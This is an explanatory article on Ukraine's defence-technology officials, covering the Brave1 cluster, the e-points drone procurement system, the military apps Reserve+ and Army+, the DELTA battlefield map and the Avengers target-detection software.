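# Ukraine's defence-tech officials and battlefield AI: Fedorov, Brave1 and Chernohorenko

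## The officials, their posts and the war they worked in

Since Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, a small group of civilian officials has changed how Ukraine develops, buys and uses drones and military software. Most of them came from the Ministry of Digital Transformation, which the government created in 2019 to put public services online. Mykhailo Fedorov ran that ministry for more than six years, then the Defence Ministry for six months. Nataliia Kushnerska was the first head of Brave1, the government's defence-technology cluster, which has funded, tested and promoted new weapons and military software since its launch on 26 April 2023. Kateryna Chernohorenko moved from Fedorov's ministry to the Defence Ministry and spent nearly two years digitising it. By December 2026, all three had left those posts.

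Many published figures about their work come from the officials themselves or from state media such as the news outlet run by UNITED24, the government's fundraising platform. A count of drones delivered or targets hit therefore means little without its source and date.

### Why drones came to dominate the war

Ukraine has fewer people than Russia and for most of the war has had fewer shells. Artillery did much of the killing in 2022, and Western factories could not make ammunition as fast as Ukrainian guns used it. The shell shortage was especially bad in the winter of 2023–24, while a large American aid package was stalled in Congress. The shortage of soldiers has lasted longer. Fedorov said on 14 January 2026, the day he became defence minister, that two million Ukrainians were evading mobilisation and that 200,000 serving soldiers were absent without leave.

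FPV (first-person-view) drones filled part of both gaps. An FPV drone is a small aircraft, typically with four rotors, whose pilot steers by watching video from its camera. It usually carries explosives into the target. A basic one costs a few hundred dollars, small workshops can assemble it from commercial parts, and the pilot can sit under cover kilometres behind the front. Unlike an ordinary shell, it can chase a moving lorry. But it carries much less explosive than a shell, and bad weather can ground it, so the army still wanted artillery.

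Both sides then built these drones in enormous numbers. Once a reconnaissance drone finds a vehicle or a soldier, an FPV drone can arrive within minutes, so drones can hit almost anything that moves within a wide belt along the front. Farrell (2026), in *Ex-defense minister Fedorov announces new 'Army of Robots' initiative*, calls driving supplies in or casualties out near the line "a near-suicidal task". Because of this danger, both armies now send ground robots (uncrewed land vehicles) on many of those trips.

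The weak point of an FPV drone is its radio link, which carries the pilot's commands to the drone and video back. An enemy can jam either channel by broadcasting noise on the same frequency. A jammer close to the drone has an advantage over a distant pilot because, in open air, a radio signal's strength falls with the square of the distance. If the antennas are alike, a jammer 100 metres from the drone needs only a ten-thousandth of the power of a pilot's transmitter 10 kilometres away to match it at the drone's receiver. The link also weakens at the end of the flight, when the drone drops low and trees or buildings block its line of sight to the pilot. The pilot is therefore most likely to lose the drone as it nears the target, which is often where the jammer is. Satellite navigation offers little help because its signals are very faint at ground level and easy to jam.

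Some drones now trail a hair-thin optical fibre instead of using radio. Jammers cannot disrupt that link, but the spool adds weight, and the fibre limits the range and can snag or break. Other drones carry software that can finish the flight without the pilot.

### Three degrees of autonomy

People use the word "autonomous" for very different machines. What separates them is who chooses the target, and when.

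A person controls a piloted weapon throughout its use. The pilot of an ordinary FPV drone sees a lorry, steers the drone into it and can still turn away at the last second. If jamming cuts the link, the drone will probably crash or miss. Ground robots are mostly piloted too. As Farrell notes, they are almost never autonomous, and an operator steers them directly, usually over the satellite internet service Starlink.

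With terminal guidance, software steers the drone for the last stretch of its flight. The pilot flies until a target such as a lorry is in view, marks it on the screen and confirms. The software then looks for the marked shape in each new frame of video and steers the drone towards it, so the drone can still hit the lorry after losing its link to the pilot. This satisfies the "human in the loop" rule, which requires a person to confirm each target before the weapon strikes. But the pilot confirms only once, and if the link is lost, nobody can call off the attack when a civilian car pulls alongside or the software starts tracking something next to the lorry instead.

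A fully autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets after launch with no further human decision. A crew might send a drone with software trained to recognise tanks towards a road behind Russian lines. The drone searches the road, classifies an object as a tank and dives at it. The crew has chosen the area and the type of target, but no person has judged whether this object is a tank.

Software that finds targets, such as a program that flags vehicles in drone video for an analyst, does not make a weapon autonomous, however good it is, as long as a person decides what to strike.

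### From online services to drones

Fedorov, born in 1991, came to government through Volodymyr Zelenskyy's 2019 presidential campaign, for which he handled the digital side (Rzheutska, 2026, *Ukraine's new defense minister Fedorov eyes army tech reform*). On 29 August 2019, aged 28, he became the first minister of digital transformation. His best-known product there was Diia, a portal and phone app for official documents and services. He kept the ministry through several changes of government and also became first deputy prime minister on 17 July 2025.

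The move into weapons began in July 2022 with the Army of Drones, a state programme that bought drones in bulk, raised donations for them, trained operators and helped set up specialised strike companies. Farrell, like most of the press, calls it Fedorov's project, while biographies of Chernohorenko credit her with starting it. She worked in his ministry at the time, so both versions may be fair.

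Chernohorenko, born in 1986, practised law until 2018 and joined the digital ministry in 2019, where she worked on Diia services such as online birth registration. In September 2023 she became deputy defence minister for digital development. She oversaw the Army+ and Reserve+ phone apps and the spread of DELTA, the military's software for sharing a live battlefield map. She also led two groups of allied countries, one supplying drones and the other computing and communications equipment. She resigned in the government reshuffle of July 2025. Since then she has taught e-governance at the Kyiv-Mohyla School of Government and worked on a digital programme for the commission that assesses Ukraine's judges. In 2026 she announced a strategy course for the owners and staff of defence-technology companies.

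It is uncertain who formally runs Brave1 in December 2026. Kushnerska headed the cluster from its launch and was still its director in 2025. By 2026 Andrii Hrytseniuk was chief executive, though the date of the handover is unclear, and the chief operating officer, Iryna Zabolotna, was speaking for the cluster in public. Militarnyi's *Andrii Hrytseniuk Steps Down as Head of Brave1 Defense Cluster* (2026) reported his departure on 19 October, and LB.ua's *Андрій Гриценюк йде з посади СЕО Brave1* (2026) added that nobody yet knew who would replace him. In late August, Liubov Shypovych, co-founder of the charitable fund Dignitas, had become deputy head of the cluster's supervisory board. Her task, according to LB.ua's *Заступницею голови наглядової ради Brave1 стала співзасновниця БФ Dignitas Любов Шипович* (2026), is to coordinate developers, the state, volunteers and the military.

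### Six months at the Defence Ministry

Zelenskyy offered Fedorov the Defence Ministry on 2 January 2026. Parliament unexpectedly failed to approve him on 13 January but approved him the next day, making him, at 34, the youngest defence minister in Ukraine's history. Zelenskyy argued that Russia could press Ukraine through sheer scale and that Ukraine had to answer with technology.

Opinion in Kyiv was divided, as the views Rzheutska collected show. The political scientist Ihor Reiterovych thought an outsider with no ties to the ministry's internal factions could change it quickly. Tetiana Nikolayenko, of the ministry's public anti-corruption council, warned that a few cans of rotten food or faulty mines could ruin him however good his numbers were. Oleksandr Hara of the Centre for Defence Strategies argued that the need for more drones did not justify putting a digital manager in charge,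 because many of the arms makers' problems, above all the limits on exports, were outside the ministry's powers.

In office, Fedorov managed by numerical targets. His strategy, which he called "Air, Land, Economy", aimed to intercept 95% of incoming aerial targets, inflict at least 200 Russian casualties for every square kilometre of ground lost, and wear down Russia's oil income with long-range strikes. He ordered audits of the ministry and the army. In a June interview he said he had given polygraph tests to officials who had drawn law enforcement's attention, and had sacked those who refused or did badly. That month the ministry announced much higher pay for front-line infantry and fixed terms of service. He also persuaded Elon Musk to cut off Starlink terminals that Russian forces were using, according to Michigan Public's *Zelenskyy fires Ukraine's tech-savvy defense minister in government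 reshuffle* (2026), a report from the American broadcaster NPR.

The same report describes a dramatic shift on the battlefield in Ukraine's favour during his tenure. The timing suggests he may have contributed, but six months is a short time, and several of the programmes behind the shift began before his appointment.

Fedorov lost his post because he fell out with the commander-in-chief, General Oleksandr Syrskyi, over how to fight and, in part, over what to buy, not because of the food cans or faulty mines. He was dismissed on 15 July 2026 after a meeting between Zelenskyy and the military leadership, according to RFE/RL's *Ukrainian Defense Minister Fedorov Sacked As Zelenskyy Continue Cabinet Shuffle*. The dismissal was part of a wider reshuffle, as parliament had accepted the resignation of the prime minister, Yuliia Svyrydenko, the day before. On 16 July Fedorov publicly accused Syrskyi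 of blocking modernisation. "The war has completely changed," he told reporters. Zelenskyy said that the two men could work together only with him as mediator, and that he was partly responsible for the failure to find unity.

Fedorov said that Syrskyi had pressed the president to remove him, and Syrskyi denied it, according to an AFP report in The Straits Times, *Ukraine's Zelensky sacks army chief* (2026). The public evidence does not settle the point. Zelenskyy's account confirms that relations between the two men broke down, but not that Syrskyi demanded Fedorov's dismissal.

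### Protests and new office-holders

Crowds gathered in Kyiv and other cities on the morning of 16 July to demand Fedorov's return. Pavlo Yelizarov, a deputy air force commander whom Fedorov's ministry had brought in to build up defences against drones, resigned in response. Zelenskyy made Yevhenii Khmara acting defence minister. Khmara had led the Security Service of Ukraine (SBU) and had taken part in long-range drone strikes on Russian oil refineries. Michigan Public expected Zelenskyy to nominate the interior minister, Ihor Klymenko, for the permanent post, but Khmara stayed on.

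On 18 July Zelenskyy filled the vacancy at the SBU and appointed Serhiy Beskrestnov as his adviser on defence technology (Dubovyk, 2026, *Zelensky Appoints New Acting SBU Head and Defense Tech Advisor*). Beskrestnov is a radio specialist known for his public commentary on jamming and drones. On 21 July, after six days of mass protest, Zelenskyy also replaced Syrskyi with Mykhailo Drapatyi, the 43-year-old commander of the joint forces. Fedorov welcomed the choice as "a breath of fresh air".

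Zelenskyy also tried to bring Fedorov back in another role. On the day he replaced Syrskyi, Zelenskyy met Fedorov and offered him a place in government. BNS's *Volodymyras Zelenskis atleido Oleksandrą Syrskį, naujuoju kariuomenės vadu paskyrė Mychailą Drapatą* (2026) quotes Zelenskyy as calling the offer fitting. Радіо Свобода's *Президент України підтвердив, що пропонував Федорову посаду, пов’язану з військовими інноваціями* later reported him confirming that the final offer was a deputy premiership for military innovation. Fedorov declined, and said at the end of July that he would not take a "decorative" post.

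### Fedorov as a private businessman

In mid-August Fedorov called for elections, directly challenging a wartime order under which Ukraine has held none. At the end of the month he toured the United States and announced a fund for defence technology. On 28 August he agreed to advise Italy's defence minister, Guido Crosetto, while continuing to live and work in Kyiv.

The Army of Robots followed on 26 September, at the IT Arena conference in Lviv. Fedorov described it as an "ecosystem" that would invest in companies, run its own projects and test machines with the military, and he made some bold forecasts about humanoid soldiers. The accompanying video of robots storming trenches was AI-generated. The project's legal form is less clear, because Fedorov named no organisation behind it and his press team had not answered the question when Farrell published.

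Militarnyi's *Former Defense Minister Fedorov and Lasar's Group Founder Launch Company* (2026) reported on 11 November that Fedorov and Yelizarov had founded Mission Defense Partners with a third owner, whom they have not named. Yelizarov holds about a third of the company. It has already shown an interceptor drone and plans to develop guidance technology and cheap missiles to use against Russian drones. Its first major investor is set to be Alex Karp, chief executive of Palantir, an American data-analysis company whose products Ukraine already uses in the war.

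Fedorov therefore has a financial interest in the kind of weapon he promoted as minister, which could bias his statements since September. Lasar's Group, the National Guard unit that Yelizarov founded and used to command, will test the company's products. Soldiers who know the designers well can give them fast and honest feedback, but they are poorly placed to judge the results independently.

Hara's complaint about exports has also resurfaced. The company's production facilities, which employ up to 1,000 people, are running at 30% of capacity, and its founders want the government to simplify sales to EU and NATO countries.

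## How Brave1 and points-based buying bring drones to the front

Fedorov helped design the Ukrainian market where his company now hopes to sell. Early in the full-scale war, workshop owners with a promising drone could try several ministries in turn, or give a few drones to a unit they knew and hope for an order. Brave1 gave them a single place to apply, and later changes let military units choose some of their own equipment.

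### From an idea to a tested weapon

Six state bodies founded Brave1: the ministries of economy, defence, digital transformation and strategic industries, the General Staff of the armed forces, and the National Security and Defence Council. The Ministry of Economy of Ukraine's *Defense tech to become one of the rapid economic growth drivers* (2023) calls it a "single window" for developers, soldiers, officials and investors. Developers apply through an online portal, and military experts judge whether the product is good and whether the front needs it. The founding bodies then agree on a priority rating. Top-rated projects move directly towards official approval, but a rating does not guarantee funding. By October 2023 Brave1 had given priority status to 294 projects and grants to 57.

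The Liut, an armoured wheeled robot with a tank machine gun, was one of the first products to take this route. Once it had priority, working models reached the front for testing within two months. A grant pays for work that a maker would otherwise fund from savings, donations or investors. Testing begins on a range and continues with a unit in combat, which replaces much of the long peacetime trials. The Backfire attack drone, which has a range of 35 kilometres, completed about 50 successful combat missions as a test before it went into mass production.

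The Defence Ministry then codifies the product, which means entering it in the military's supply catalogue so that the state can buy it. The maker can list it on Brave1 Market, the online catalogue that opened in April 2025. Units had previously depended on what the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Troops have placed $1 billion in orders in the first year* (2026) describes as a closed state supply system. By November 2026 the catalogue held about 1,800 items, according to Mukhina (2026), in *What do front-line units pick most from Ukraine’s … weapons store?*

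After delivery, soldiers report faults to the maker. Valeriya Ionan, a former deputy of Fedorov's at the digital ministry, writes in UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Built Its Defense Tech Ecosystem on Trust, And It’s Paying Off* (2026) that an engineer in Kyiv can receive data from the front, find a fault, send out a fix and check it within days. She says the same cycle takes months or years in most countries, but offers no measurements for either claim.

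### Larger grants and more companies

Brave1 started with 100 million hryvnias (UAH), worth about $2.7 million at the time. By April 2025 it had awarded more than 540 grants worth UAH 2.2 billion, according to Ukrinform's *Brave1 Market, a marketplace of the latest technologies for the Ukrainian military* (2025). By mid-2026 Brave1 counted over 750 grants worth UAH 3.7 billion.

That makes the average grant about UAH 4.9 million, or between $110,000 and $135,000 depending on the year's exchange rate. This is roughly six to nine times the typical grant in August 2023, which was $15,000–20,000. The average understates the change because it includes the small early grants. Between April 2025 and mid-2026, Brave1 awarded about 210 grants worth UAH 1.5 billion, or about UAH 7 million each. A drone prototype can cost a few thousand dollars, but Brave1 now also funds missiles, lasers and explosives.

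Brave1's membership also grew. Kushnerska counted more than 1,500 companies and 3,500 registered products in Ukrinform's *ShaBlia turrets, Rys platforms, Liut combat robot* (2025), and Iryna Zabolotna, the chief operating officer, told 24 Канал in August 2026 that there were over 2,500 companies and 5,000 products. Kushnerska said that Brave1 participants had created about 80% of the defence technology in use at the front. But she also said that about 90% of drone and ground-robot makers were members, so we can't tell from the 80% figure how much of that technology would exist without Brave1. She also cited a rise in private investment from $8 million in 2023 to $40 million in 2024, which is better evidence of Brave1's effect, although investors had other reasons to take an interest in Ukrainian drones.

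### How a hit becomes an order

The Army of Drones Bonus programme, better known as e-points, began in 2024 and took its present form on 1 August 2025. After a drone strikes a Russian soldier or vehicle, the crew's unit uploads the footage to DELTA. A claim for points needs at least two videos, according to The Washington Post's *Ukraine turns war into a video game, with points and prizes* (2026). One usually comes from the attacking drone, whose picture cuts out on impact, and the other from a surveillance drone that films the result. Specialists at Brave1 check the footage and credit points to the unit. A commander can then log in to Brave1 Market through DELTA and spend the points on drones, ground robots or jamming equipment.

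Brave1 has verified hits since 2025. It also funds and promotes the products that buyers judge by those hits, so it has an interest in high totals. Outsiders cannot inspect most of the footage.

Ukraine now classifies the point values, so the last public scale dates from autumn 2025. *Ukraine has gamified its war effort*, a New York Times report (Barker, 2025), gave the values for soldiers, and the trade site DroneXL (2025) gave those for vehicles. UNITED24 Media had published an earlier version of the scale.

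| Verified result | Early 2025 | Autumn 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Infantryman killed | 6 | 12 |
| Infantryman wounded | not published | 8 |
| Drone pilot killed | not published | 25 |
| Soldier captured with a drone's help | not published | 120 |
| Tank destroyed | 40 | 40 |
| Rocket launcher destroyed | up to 50 | up to 50 |

Since then the Defence Ministry has announced only relative values. UNN's *Ministry of Defense doubles "bonuses" for destroying enemy drone operators* (2026) reported that in April 2026 the ministry made a drone operator worth twice as much as an infantryman. Laichter's *Ukraine offers fivefold reward points to military units for downing jet drones* (2026) reported that on 4 December it made a jet-powered attack drone worth five times as much as a propeller-driven one.

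Suppose a drone company kills 20 infantrymen, wounds ten, kills two drone pilots and destroys a tank in one month. On the autumn 2025 scale, it earns 240 + 80 + 50 + 40 = 410 points. In Ukrinform's *Нацгвардія накопичила на Brave1 Market понад 1,7 мільйона балів за бойові результати* (2026), the National Guard's commander valued his units' 1.7 million points at $195 million, or about $115 a point. At that rate, the company could order about $47,000 of equipment, or 94 FPV drones at $500 each. This example is only illustrative because it combines a 2025 scale with a 2026 price.

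At those values, killing an infantryman earns points worth $1,380, less than the price of three drones. A company that uses three or more drones per kill therefore still needs ordinary supplies to replace them all.

### Who pays and delivers

The Defence Procurement Agency, which buys for the ministry, signs the contract, pays the maker and arranges delivery through its ordering system, DOT-Chain Defence. The unit never handles the money. Units can order through the system directly, with money allotted to them from the state budget, or through Brave1 Market, with e-points.

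Deliveries took ten days on average in the first weeks, according to the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine's *Military units have ordered drones worth over UAH 1 billion* (2025). In November 2026, in-stock items took about eight days. As minister, Fedorov introduced a 70% advance payment on e-points orders, which helps small makers buy parts before delivery.

The Defence Ministry's *Nearly half a million UAVs and other equipment delivered to the military* (2026) reported that 485,000 items worth UAH 31.4 billion had been delivered through DOT-Chain Defence so far that year. The ministry's *Over 500,000 drones ordered by the military through Brave1 Market*, from June 2026, reported UAH 33 billion of e-points orders in a little under a year. The first total covers deliveries and the second covers orders, over different periods. Adding them may count some drones twice, because e-points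 orders also pass through DOT-Chain Defence.

The ministry reported $1 billion of orders in the programme's first year, to August 2026, and Mukhina reported over $2 billion by 11 November. Adding the second billion in that time would have taken about $300 million of orders a month, but the highest monthly total up to August was little more than $110 million, in June. Either orders rose sharply after August or the two totals count different things.

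E-points are a small part of Ukraine's drone buying. In the first half of 2026 the agency signed drone contracts worth UAH 333.6 billion, according to the ministry's *Drone contracts totaling more than UAH 333 billion signed for the military* (2026). Units' e-points orders total UAH 33 billion, which would be only about a tenth of that sum even if units had placed them all in those six months.

### Objections to the points

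Some soldiers dislike the idea itself. A drone commander with the call sign Stun told Barker it was "a brutal game — human lives turned into points". The scale also gave crews a reason to strike a wounded soldier again, because in autumn 2025 they earned 8 points for wounding a soldier and 12 for killing him. The laws of war forbid attacks on people whose wounds have left them unable to fight.

Officials reply that units use the points to buy equipment and also earn them by saving lives. A capture earned ten times as many points as a kill, partly because Ukraine needs prisoners to exchange. Supply runs and evacuations of the wounded also earn points, and ground robots carried out a record 598 verified evacuations in October 2026. These are good reasons to keep the programme, but the incentive to strike twice remains.

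Another worry is that units will chase easy points and neglect duller work. Officials respond by adjusting the points. They doubled the reward for hitting Russian infantry in September 2025, when Russia was pulling its vehicles back and sending small groups forward on foot. In spring 2026 they added snipers and mobile air-defence crews to the system, along with extra points for new tactics, according to the ministry's *Updated e-Points system*. Reconnaissance crews can earn points by marking a target on a map for another unit to hit, according to The Guardian's *Ukrainian computer game-style drone attack system goes ‘viral’* (2025).

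Fedorov said that an earlier increase in the reward for killing a Russian soldier, from two points to six, doubled the number killed within a month. Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian drone operators get game-styled points for Russian kills* cites a Politico interview for this claim. If he is right, units respond strongly to point values, and a badly chosen value would misdirect them just as quickly.

The points may also make strong units stronger at the expense of the rest. Fedorov told The Guardian that killing more infantry brings a unit more drones to kill more infantry, which he called "a kind of self-reinforcing cycle". UNITED24 Media argued that the system is fairer than what came before, because an effective but little-known unit can earn drones without a famous name or press coverage. That is a fair point about donations, which tend to go to well-known brigades. But a skilled crew on a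 quiet stretch of front has fewer targets, and so fewer chances to earn points.

The best answer was the Basic Level project, introduced in 2026, which guarantees units a monthly minimum of the most widely used drones. It began with units holding a sector and in combat.

### Fedorov's attempt to buy by numbers

As minister, Fedorov tried to apply the same approach to the much larger central budget. To meet the targets in his Air, Land, Economy strategy, he needed interceptor drones for air defence, short-range drones and ground robots for the front line, and long-range drones to cut Russia's oil income. In January 2026, Zelenskyy set a related target of about 50,000 Russian losses a month, which he called the "optimal level" because Russia could not replace that many.

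Since March the ministry has ranked drone models for central purchase by combat data from DELTA, e-points and the ordering systems. The General Staff uses the ranking and units' requests to draw up a list of types and quantities, and the procurement agency signs the contracts. The ministry said this would reduce personal influence and corruption. But a new model has no combat record, and a good drone used by unskilled crews will rank low.

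The ministry bought more drones in four months than in all of 2025, according to its *Mykhailo Fedorov highlights 22 key achievements of the Ministry of Defence* (2026). By October, after Fedorov had left, the agency's drone orders for the year were 5.5 times the 2025 level and deliveries were almost 3.7 times as high, according to Powers (2026), in *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*. That headline is wrong on two counts, because the figure describes deliveries rather than production, and 3.7 times as many is a rise of 270%.

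Fedorov has also said that drones and other new technology rose from 60% to 90% of weapons spending. These figures are not in his list of 22 achievements, and they depend on what he counts as new technology.

### The quarrel over infantry and artillery

Fedorov accused Syrskyi of blocking modernisation and said on 16 July that the general refused to acknowledge problems in the army (Kostezh and Struck-Feshchenko, *Fedorov Accuses Syrsky of ‘Thinking How to Split the Country’*, 2026). Syrskyi responded that afternoon by calling for unity and a focus on winning the war (Struck-Feshchenko, *Syrsky Answers Fedorov’s Criticism, Calls for Focus on Winning the War*, 2026).

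The March procedure gave generals and some contractors a reason to resist, though this does not prove that anyone obstructed Fedorov. It narrowed the generals' freedom to choose and threatened contractors whose drones ranked low. But the General Staff still wrote the final list, so the decision remained with the military.

The generals complained that he underrated infantry and artillery, and there is a good case for both. Drones can kill soldiers who attack a trench, but infantry usually have to hold it. A drone commander with the call sign Condor, whose unit made 90% of its hits with drones, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that infantry, artillery and mortars still mattered. Experts at the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, urged NATO countries to refocus on artillery and aircraft because Russian defences against drones had become so strong. However, Zelenskyy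 announced in April 2026 that drones and ground robots had captured a Russian position without infantry. He did not say where or when this happened, or whether Ukraine had kept the position.

However, Fedorov's record does not look like neglect. In 2026 the procurement agency placed its largest order ever by value, for long-range 155 mm artillery shells. Competitive tenders cut the cost of such shells by more than 16%. Fedorov also raised infantry pay. The two men probably disagreed over priorities and control, and the public evidence does not show which of them had the better plan for the front.

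### Which results came from buying policy

Ukraine recorded about 105,800 drone hits in January 2026 and 257,264 in October, according to *Ukraine kept its battlefield receipts for allied cashback* (Averre, 2026). A hit means the drone struck its target, whether or not it destroyed it. Hits on soldiers rose much less. Zelenskyy gave a figure of 35,000 killed or badly wounded for December 2025 in a speech published by his office, and the Defence Ministry verified just over 41,000 hits on soldiers in October 2026. Most of the year's growth therefore came from other targets, such as vehicles, equipment and Russian drones. The programme also widened its list of targets during 2026, which makes totals from different months harder to compare.

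In the same speech, Zelenskyy said that drones were destroying more than 80% of enemy targets. His figure was for targets, but many articles treat such figures as the share of Russian casualties that drones cause. Condor's 90% describes one drone unit, so it is weak evidence about the whole army. Counts that rely on video are also biased towards drones, because an attack drone films its own strike, while filming where a shell lands requires a separate aircraft.

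The buying policy increased the number of drones, sped up deliveries and widened the choice. More drones almost certainly meant more hits. But higher spending mattered as much as the buying method, since the value of drone contracts doubled between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. Russian tactics also contributed, because commanders kept sending small groups of infantry across open ground.

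Fedorov can claim credit for arranging the February 2026 cut-off of Russian access to Starlink, but it was not a result of the e-points or procurement reforms. The ministry says the cut-off greatly reduced Russia's ability to use drones. It probably helped Ukraine by protecting its troops and disrupting Russian attacks, effects that would mostly not show up in a count of Ukrainian hits. Verified hits on soldiers were about 35,000 in both December, before the cut-off, and March, after it.

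Air defence also improved during Fedorov's six months. He says the share of drones intercepted rose from 83% to 91%, and the share of cruise missiles from 47% to 87%. Interceptor drones can explain part of the improvement against drones but little of the improvement against cruise missiles, because stopping a cruise missile usually takes a fighter aircraft or a much more expensive missile. Yelizarov's work in the air force and a new review after every large attack may also have helped.

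By May the Russian advance had slowed. Michael Kofman of the Carnegie Endowment told The Washington Post that Russia could not build up reserves at its current rate of losses. Franz-Stefan Gady, an analyst in Vienna, agreed that Russia was probably losing more men than it recruited but thought it would not run out of them.

The October count of hits on soldiers was the highest since the programme began, according to Ukrinform's *У жовтні Сили оборони ліквідували майже 24 тисячі російських загарбників* (2026). Fedorov had left office three months earlier and his successor was running the system, though drones ordered under Fedorov were probably still arriving. Russian losses also usually rise in autumn, as soldiers lose the cover of leaves.

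## Chernohorenko's digitisation and the software that finds targets

The monthly counts of hits come from DELTA, one of the systems Chernohorenko oversaw at the Defence Ministry. Much of her work there, though, dealt with paperwork. According to figures cited in *Apps at War* (Arnold, Roller and Zhyvogliad, 2026), the military produced nearly 20 million paper requests a year at the peak, and each took about 100 minutes to prepare. Commanders spent up to 70% of their time on clerical work.

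Chernohorenko told Reuters in February 2024 that digital tools could save commanders and soldiers hours. That year the ministry abolished 16 paper logs of military property, merged 12 personnel logs into one electronic document, and launched two phone apps.

### Reserve+ and Army+

Reserve+, an app released in May 2024, is for civilians who may be called up. Ukraine's military register, a database named Oberih, had many missing or outdated entries after the invasion. A man of call-up age can use the app to correct his address, request a deferment or a medical referral, check whether a summons is genuine, and pay a fine for breaking the registration rules. The app also displays a registration document with a QR code for police to scan.

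Oberih draws on at least 14 other state sources, so it can confirm many deferments, such as a student's, without new paperwork. Arnold and colleagues report that by early 2026, more than 60% of new deferment applications started in the Reserve+ app, and the state extended about 90% of existing deferments automatically. The app had over 4 million users after a year, according to the Defence Ministry's *Reserve+ one year on*, and over 6 million by December 2025.

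Army+ followed in August 2024 for serving soldiers. It mainly replaces the paper report, the formal request a soldier submits for leave, a payment or a certificate. The soldier fills in a form and signs it electronically. The commander has 72 hours to answer and must give a reason for any refusal, and the system flags late replies. Soldiers can also use the app to request a transfer, but not from a combat unit to a support unit. Transfer requests go to the Armed Forces Personnel Centre, which has the same deadline. More than 55,000 soldiers had transferred this way by the end of 2025, and a transfer took about two weeks instead of three to nine months.

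The user totals overstate how much soldiers rely on Army+. More than a million had signed in by late 2025, but only about half a million used it regularly, according to the ministry's *Army+ app major update introduces digital ID, Pulse feed and easier access*. The ministry's *Army+ in 2025* gives a total of more than one million reports for the year, with 760,000 approved, but Arnold and colleagues cite ministry data showing over 1.5 million.

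Chernohorenko estimated in 2025 that the two apps had saved soldiers and government staff over 70 million hours. Little of that can have come from Army+. Soldiers sent 500,000 reports in its first ten months, according to the ministry's *Service members have submitted 500,000 electronic reports through the Army+ app*, and even if each one saved the full 100 minutes, that is under a million hours. Reserve+ would have to account for the rest, about 17 hours for each of its 4 million users at the time. Some people surely avoided days of queueing, but 17 hours is a high average, and Arnold and colleagues quote the estimate without giving a method.

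### Fairness and data security

The apps speed up paperwork, but they do not settle who has to fight or for how long. Arnold and colleagues, who received data from the ministry, are broadly favourable to the apps but call the lack of a clear demobilisation policy the most pressing problem. In early 2026, men who had volunteered in 2022 still had to serve until martial law ended. The apps may also have made coercion more efficient before they made service more bearable, because the ministry sometimes introduced enforcement tools faster than visible improvements.

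Ukraine's human rights ombudsman received 6,127 complaints in 2025, far more than in earlier years. Common subjects included unlawful detention in enlistment offices, superficial medical examinations and mishandled deferments. The Reserve+ app was supposed to fix the problems with deferments. It probably has for students whose university records are in order, but a standard form leaves little room for unusual family situations, and some people can't or won't use an app.

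Putting so much in one database also creates a single point of failure. A long outage or a successful cyberattack could halt mobilisation. Arnold and colleagues found no public report of a major or lasting breach, despite constant Russian attempts.

The known frauds were cruder. The Security Service of Ukraine broke up a group that sold access to a copy of Reserve+ for 1,200 hryvnias ($26) a month. More than 4,000 people registered, and users could add a deferment to the copy and show it to police or recruitment staff. An officer who scans the QR code against the register should be able to spot such a fake. Scanning doesn't help if the register itself is wrong, and prosecutors have also opened cases against recruitment officials for altering records without authority.

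### How DELTA turns a sighting into a strike

DELTA existed before Chernohorenko joined the government. Aerorozvidka, a volunteer group that develops drones and software for the military, created an early version in 2015, according to *The Heart of War*, from the Washington think tank CEPA. *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, contrasts this bottom-up start with the Pentagon's long, centrally managed struggle to connect its own forces. Chernohorenko oversaw DELTA's spread to every branch of the armed forces and its certification under NATO standards in 2024. The ministry also added Vezha, a module that gathers live drone video, while she was in office.

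Suppose a reconnaissance drone films a howitzer under some trees. The video streams into Vezha, where an operator spots the gun and marks its coordinates. The mark appears on DELTA's shared map, where a commander picks a weapon and assigns the strike. The crew then records the result and includes video if its unit wants e-points.

The map also stores the history of targets. In *Ukraine's Most Potent Weapon*, an officer clicks on a red diamond marking a Russian howitzer and sees when it was first spotted, how often Ukrainian units have attacked it and which units they were. The next crew can then avoid wasting a drone on a wreck or repeating an approach that failed. According to RealClearDefense (2026), DELTA also exchanges data with 15 systems from ten countries, including TOPAZ, a Polish artillery fire-control system.

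A battalion chief of staff in Ukraine's Khartiia Corps said that artillery once took at least 20 minutes to fire its first rounds at a reported position, and now takes three to five. This is one officer's estimate, and having more drones overhead must have helped too. But he is a better witness than the ministry because he uses the system and did not build it.

### What Mission Control added

Mission Control, DELTA's module for managing drone flights, was already well established when Fedorov presented it as a revolutionary project in January 2026. When the ministry opened it to all DELTA users in January 2025, over 300 units had flown more than 200,000 missions with it, according to the ministry's *Kateryna Chernohorenko: The Mission Control module is now accessible to all DELTA users*. Militarnyi's *DELTA Update Will Allow to Plan UAV Crews’ Missions* explained that commanders could already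 use it to plan routes, pass tasks to crews and coordinate flights with jamming and air-defence units. That coordination matters because Ukrainian jammers and gunners can bring down Ukrainian drones.

Fedorov's order made the module compulsory. The ministry's *Mykhailo Fedorov signs order to launch Mission Control* says that every crew must enter its type of drone, launch point, route and task, and that the software generates the reports soldiers used to write by hand. By March all corps were using it. Commanders from battalion level up to the General Staff could see the data within minutes, according to the ministry's *Two months since the launch of Mission Control within the DELTA ecosystem*.

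The order could fill a gap in the e-points data. Units claim points for their successes, so the data contains little about flights that achieved nothing. With every flight recorded, the ministry can see that a crew with 30 hits from 60 flights is probably more effective than one with 40 hits from 200, if they face similar targets. But Fedorov also planned monthly rankings, which give crews a reason to leave out their failures.

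### Avengers: 70% of what?

Vezha collects far more video than people can watch closely. By August 2026 the ministry's detection software, Avengers, was processing over 100,000 drone streams a month. The ministry's Center for Innovation and Development of Defence Technologies, which also developed DELTA, built Avengers.

To train a model like this one, people go through thousands of still frames from video, draw a box around each vehicle and label its type. The model learns which patterns go with which label. Given a new frame, it produces its own boxes, each with a type, such as "tank", and a confidence score. The software shows the operator only the boxes above a chosen score. The operator then judges whether the object is real and worth putting on the map, and a commander decides whether to strike it.

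Avengers was already in use in 2024. *Ukraine showcases battlefield technology at NATO Edge 24*, from NATO's communications agency (NCIA), reported that Avengers was detecting 12,000 pieces of enemy equipment a week. The software must have counted many of them more than once, since that rate would give more than 600,000 in a year.

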